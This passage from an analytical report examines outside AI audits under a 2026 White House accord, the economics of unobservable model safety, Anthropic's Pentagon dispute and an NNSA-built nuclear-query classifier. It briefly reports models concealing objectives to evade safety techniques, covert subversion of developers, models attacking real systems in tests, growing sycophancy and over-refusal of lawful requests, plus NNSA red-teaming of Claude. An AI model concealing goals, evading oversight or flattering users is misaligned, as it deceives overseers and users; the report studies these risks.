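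Outside auditors with security clearances could be more independent, if the Pentagon admitted them and let them publish some of their findings. In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access to training, testing and deployment that employees have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims, try to prove or disprove them, and report the results publicly. Apollo, which tests models for covert attempts to subvert their developers, wrote the proposal with that danger in mind, but the method would also suit Anthropic's claim about Claude Gov. An evaluator inside the company could read the test records and repeat the tests on the finished model before delivery, without seeing any secret reports. The evaluator would also need access to the customer's network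 to learn how the model behaves after delivery.

### The auditors due by December 31

Six companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

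- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that someone fixes the problems

The auditors are also supposed to assess whether the systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This criterion is close to AISI's definition of alignment.

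On December 3 the White House announced that the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. An auditor hired on time may therefore have no agreed standards to audit against for the first month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the arrangement is voluntary and has no deadline for finishing an audit.

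Neither Mascellino nor The Jerusalem Post mentions classified or government versions. The accord arguably includes them, because it covers controls during "deployment", and putting a model on a Pentagon network is a deployment. But the accord is a promise by the companies. The Pentagon did not agree to let their auditors in, and the companies can show auditors only what they can see themselves.

The commitment would therefore cover more at some companies than at others. OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards on the classified network, so a cleared auditor could test them there. At Anthropic, an auditor could examine how the company trained and tested Claude Gov, but would find few company-run controls to inspect after delivery. Google has agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, so its auditor would need to know which settings the Pentagon had requested.

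Emil Michael, who negotiated the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that set these dates. His role gives a major customer a say in how the auditing develops, which is a conflict of interest if he wants the models quickly. He could also press the Pentagon to admit the auditors. He has reason to do so, since an audit could count mistaken refusals of lawful requests, which he has complained about.

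## Does a reputation for safety win defense business, and what does that business do to the research?

The outside auditors due by December 31 could change what buyers know about companies' safety work and how much companies earn from it. A company that spends more on safety is currently selling a quality its customers can hardly see, and economists have long argued that such qualities tend to go unrewarded.

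### A quality the buyer cannot see

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) described a used-car market in which sellers know whether a car is good and buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer the price of an average car, which is too little for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case, nobody trades.

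Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, described "credence" qualities, which a buyer cannot judge in normal use even after the purchase. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, because the patient feels the same afterward whether or not the organ was diseased. An analyst learns within a day how fast a language model is, but she may never learn that it left a warning out of a summary unless someone reads the original report.

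Suppose two companies each offer the Pentagon a model (the numbers here are invented). Supplying a model costs $50 million, and one company spends another $20 million to make serious failures rarer. The Pentagon values the safer model at $90 million and the other at $60 million, so the safety work adds more value than it costs. But if officials cannot tell which model is safer, they will pay at most the average, $75 million, for either.

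| Situation | Price | Careful company's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon cannot tell the models apart | $75m each | $5m | $25m |
| The careful company stops its safety work and the Pentagon knows | $60m each | $10m | $10m |
| A $5m audit, paid for by the careful company, identifies the safer model | $90m and $60m | $15m | $10m |

Without an audit, the careful company doubles its profit by dropping its safety work, even though the price falls. With a reliable audit, it profits more by continuing that work, unless the audit costs more than $10 million.

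An audit helps only if the Pentagon wants what the audit measures. If officials valued the extra safety at $10 million instead of $30 million, the careful company would only break even, before paying the auditor. If they saw the extra safety as a defect, a perfect audit result would lose the company the sale.

Akerlof also discussed guarantees and brand names as remedies. A guarantee is hard to give for the worst failures. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A brand name protects buyers because they can punish a company that disappoints them, but they first have to notice that it has.

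### Four companies and one ceiling

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four companies with very different safety records contracts worth up to $200 million each. The equal ceilings might mean that the Pentagon could not tell the companies' models apart. But they are also a convenient way to start a trial of several suppliers, and the amounts actually paid could differ.

The difference in quality was partly visible, since government reviewers had already raised concerns about Grok that they did not have about Claude. The officials who made the awards either did not know of those reviews or did not think the concerns justified a smaller award.

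| Company | Safety claim when it announced the 2025 award | Ceiling | Classified work by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testing and strict policies make Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive work | $200m | Excluded, with about 90 percent moved to others |
| OpenAI | "Safe" tools, used within its policies | $200m | Agreement since February |
| Google | "Responsible" AI, without explanation | $200m | Agreement since April |
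| xAI | None | $200m | Agreement since February |

The company that made the strongest claims about its safety work lost its place as a supplier, while the one that made no such claims gained a place. A premium for safety would produce the opposite result, but four sellers and one buyer are far too few to establish a pattern.

### Why Claude came first

Anthropic had an early lead on classified networks. Much of that lead came from its partnership with Palantir and Amazon, since Palantir already had an accredited environment.

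Agencies would not have bothered with a weak model, but OpenAI and Google also had strong models in 2024, so capability alone does not explain why Claude entered this market before theirs. Both companies also hesitated, which helped Claude. Google still had its pledge against weapons work, and OpenAI says it held back because its safeguards were not ready. If so, concern about safety kept OpenAI from entering the market early.

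There is some evidence that safety work helped Anthropic win defense business. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company had worked for more than a year with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, on ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The partnership began in April 2024, about two months before Anthropic started supporting the military. Safety testing gave the company an early relationship with an agency that guards some of the government's most sensitive secrets. That may have reassured other agencies, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and Anthropic and Palantir hardly mentioned safety research when they announced their arrangement.

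The way the Pentagon replaced Claude suggests that it did not consider Anthropic's safety work essential. Under Secretary Emil Michael praised the replacements for their speed and popularity. Vincent also quoted an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and said they can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents or use the model inside an inbox. Users notice speed and convenience at once, but neither official would have mentioned a summary that left out a warning unless someone had caught the omission.

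### The exclusion as a test

In 2026, a reputation for safety evidently did not in itself disqualify a company from defense business. The Pentagon objected to contractual limits on how it could use Claude, but had no complaint about Anthropic's interpretability research or its tests for deception. OpenAI announced similar red lines, claimed more safeguards than Anthropic had, and got its agreement within hours.

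The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. If Judge Rita Lin was right that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, a company with the same policies whose chief executive said less in public might have kept its contract.

Anthropic's other disputes with the administration make the episode even harder to interpret. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, and that the company disabled them for all customers to ensure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the restrictions, and that the Department of War announced on X that Monday that it had moved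 at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. Some parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's most capable product while others were removing it.

A researcher would need many contracts, independent measurements of each model's safety, and information about price, capability and terms to isolate the effect of safety. The exclusion does show that a reputation for safety is not enough to keep a defense customer, but such a reputation may still help a company that accepts the customer's terms.

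### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic had to describe the damage to investors when it prepared to go public. Its prospectus put government agency contracts at less than 1 percent of annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026).

The Pentagon contract was small even by that measure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in the contract's $200 million ceiling in about 26 hours, and the $2 million that the Pentagon is known to have committed in about 16 minutes. This comparison makes the contract look a little smaller than it was, because Anthropic was a much smaller company when it signed, and sales through partners such as Palantir may not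 count as government contracts.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, told its investors that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms without losing much direct revenue, but SpaceX would have had to consider the effect on its rocket and satellite business.

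The larger danger to Anthropic was that the government's hostility would affect its dealings with other customers and suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) gave the example of Nvidia, which does business with the military and sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have forced Nvidia to choose between Anthropic and the military. The formal designation was much narrower, as Anthropic assured its customers.

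Anthropic still warned investors of possible "material revenue losses". Nolan adds that the company thinks customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection, whatever the outcome of the lawsuits. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from being sued, so the warning does not show that customers left.

The public response to the dispute was favorable at first. On February 28, the day after the break with the Pentagon, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US rankings, according to an article reposted by LightSource. Free downloads bring in little money by themselves, and after a week of headlines some people would have downloaded the app out of curiosity, whichever side they took.

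Revenue is better evidence, and it kept growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put growth at 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, which he considered disappointing by the company's standards. His explanations included rivals' better models and customers' dislike of some recent versions of Claude. If he is right, commercial buyers responded more to the quality of the product than to the Pentagon's opinion of Anthropic. We can't tell from total revenue whether Anthropic would have grown faster without the dispute or more slowly without the publicity.

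People who downloaded Claude that weekend had learned that Anthropic would give up a contract over surveillance and weapons, but nothing new about how often Claude makes mistakes. "Safety" can mean that a company keeps to its limits or that its models are dependable, and the dispute strengthened only Anthropic's reputation for the first. The refusal was convincing evidence of Anthropic's commitment because a less committed seller would probably not have risked so much.

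### Safety in a prospectus

Anthropic presents safety to investors as part of its identity. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. It calls this structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety.

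Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warned that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). This suggests that the company did not expect safety to win it government contracts.

Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He noted that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did. The example of the two sellers explains why. A company that bears a cost alone cannot charge more for a benefit its customers do not see. If every company bears the cost, no competitor gains an advantage by avoiding it.

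Warnings about danger can also sell a product by advertising its power. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for cynics who regard such warnings as marketing. Anthropic had described its Mythos Preview model as too dangerous to release publicly, and two months later released Fable, a version with guardrails. A general who hears that a model is too dangerous for the public learns that it is capable, but not that it will summarize his reports correctly. The warning may also have been true, since Mythos models later attacked real systems during tests.

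The State of AI argued that talk of existential risk had long had few drawbacks for Anthropic and had set it apart from competitors, but that the company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Unlike Akerlof's car dealer, who knows which cars are bad, an AI company may be unable to fully observe the safety it is selling, so even an honest company could overstate it.

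### What the research gains

Defense contracts have brought Anthropic too little money to matter much to its research, which is typical of the field. Bowne pointed out that commercial companies, selling mainly to civilians, pay for most AI development, whereas governments financed many earlier military technologies. Federal money probably matters more to university researchers, who don't have billions in sales revenue.

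Gaining knowledge is a better reason for the work. An AI company can hire physicists, but it cannot look up which questions would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because that information is classified. In its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, Anthropic planned to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data and to work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Little is public about the results, but Anthropic's work with the NNSA is much better documented.

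#### The nuclear classifier

NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to find out what the models would reveal. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that examines conversations as they happen.

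The NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could show the other its best test material. They instead tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic improved it and repeated the process.

Anthropic reported that in this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. The errors were therefore all dangerous prompts that the classifier missed. They made up 5.2 percent of the dangerous prompts and 3.8 percent of the whole test, so about 73 percent of the test prompts must have been dangerous.

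Dangerous conversations are much rarer in real use than in the test. Suppose users hold 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 dangerous ones. A classifier with the same detection rate and a false alarm rate of 1 percent would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and flag 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99 flags in 100 would be mistaken. The test could not rule out a 1 percent false alarm rate because it contained only about 80 harmless prompts. Under the rule of three, zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 4 percent.

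The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice but gave no error rates for real traffic.

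The classifier is a good example of a safeguard that a company could not have built as well alone. It is weaker evidence that selling to the military improves alignment research, because the partner was not the military but an Energy Department agency whose job includes preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The classifier also catches people who misuse Claude, and does not make Claude itself more honest or less likely to break rules to reach a goal.

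Anthropic also offered its approach to competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If every company screens for nuclear weapons questions, the public is safer, but a buyer has no reason to pay one company more for that safeguard.

### What the research may lose

Defense customers want models that refuse less, which gives companies an incentive to assign researchers to that problem. Part of this work is good safety research, because a model needs better judgment to tell a cleared analyst's question from a terrorist's than to refuse both. The risk is that companies will neglect safety research that has no obvious customer. An official who would notice within a week that a new version refuses fewer lawful requests may not notice that it has become more willing to agree with her.

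The Pentagon accounts for a small share of Anthropic's revenue, which should limit this pressure. Companies that depend more on government work will face more of it. But the supply-chain-risk designation gave the department leverage far beyond what it spends. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic may avoid research whose results could oblige them to restrict a military use. This is an inference from incentives, and confirming it would require figures on how each company divides its researchers' time.

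Secrecy does more certain harm. If an analyst discovers that a model drops negations when it translates intercepted messages, researchers elsewhere cannot repeat the experiment or propose a fix. Secrecy also preserves the problem Akerlof described, because a careful company cannot distinguish itself with good results it may not publish. The NNSA partly solved this by preparing material it could share, and the Pentagon could do the same with examples of failures after removing the sensitive details.

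Google DeepMind clearly lost an alignment researcher, Alex Turner, because of its defense work. Before resigning, he had spent two months opposing the classified deal instead of doing research. This is only one case, and hundreds of Google employees who signed the letter against classified work did not publicly resign over it.

Anthropic's losses have more to do with commercial competition. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, told The Wall Street Journal that safety work at the company was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company, by then worth $1 trillion, and the safety movement that helped create it.

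Coxon had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Such a reputation can therefore help a company recruit even when no customer pays for it. A company that takes on defense work could lose this advantage if the researchers it wants to hire stop believing in the reputation.
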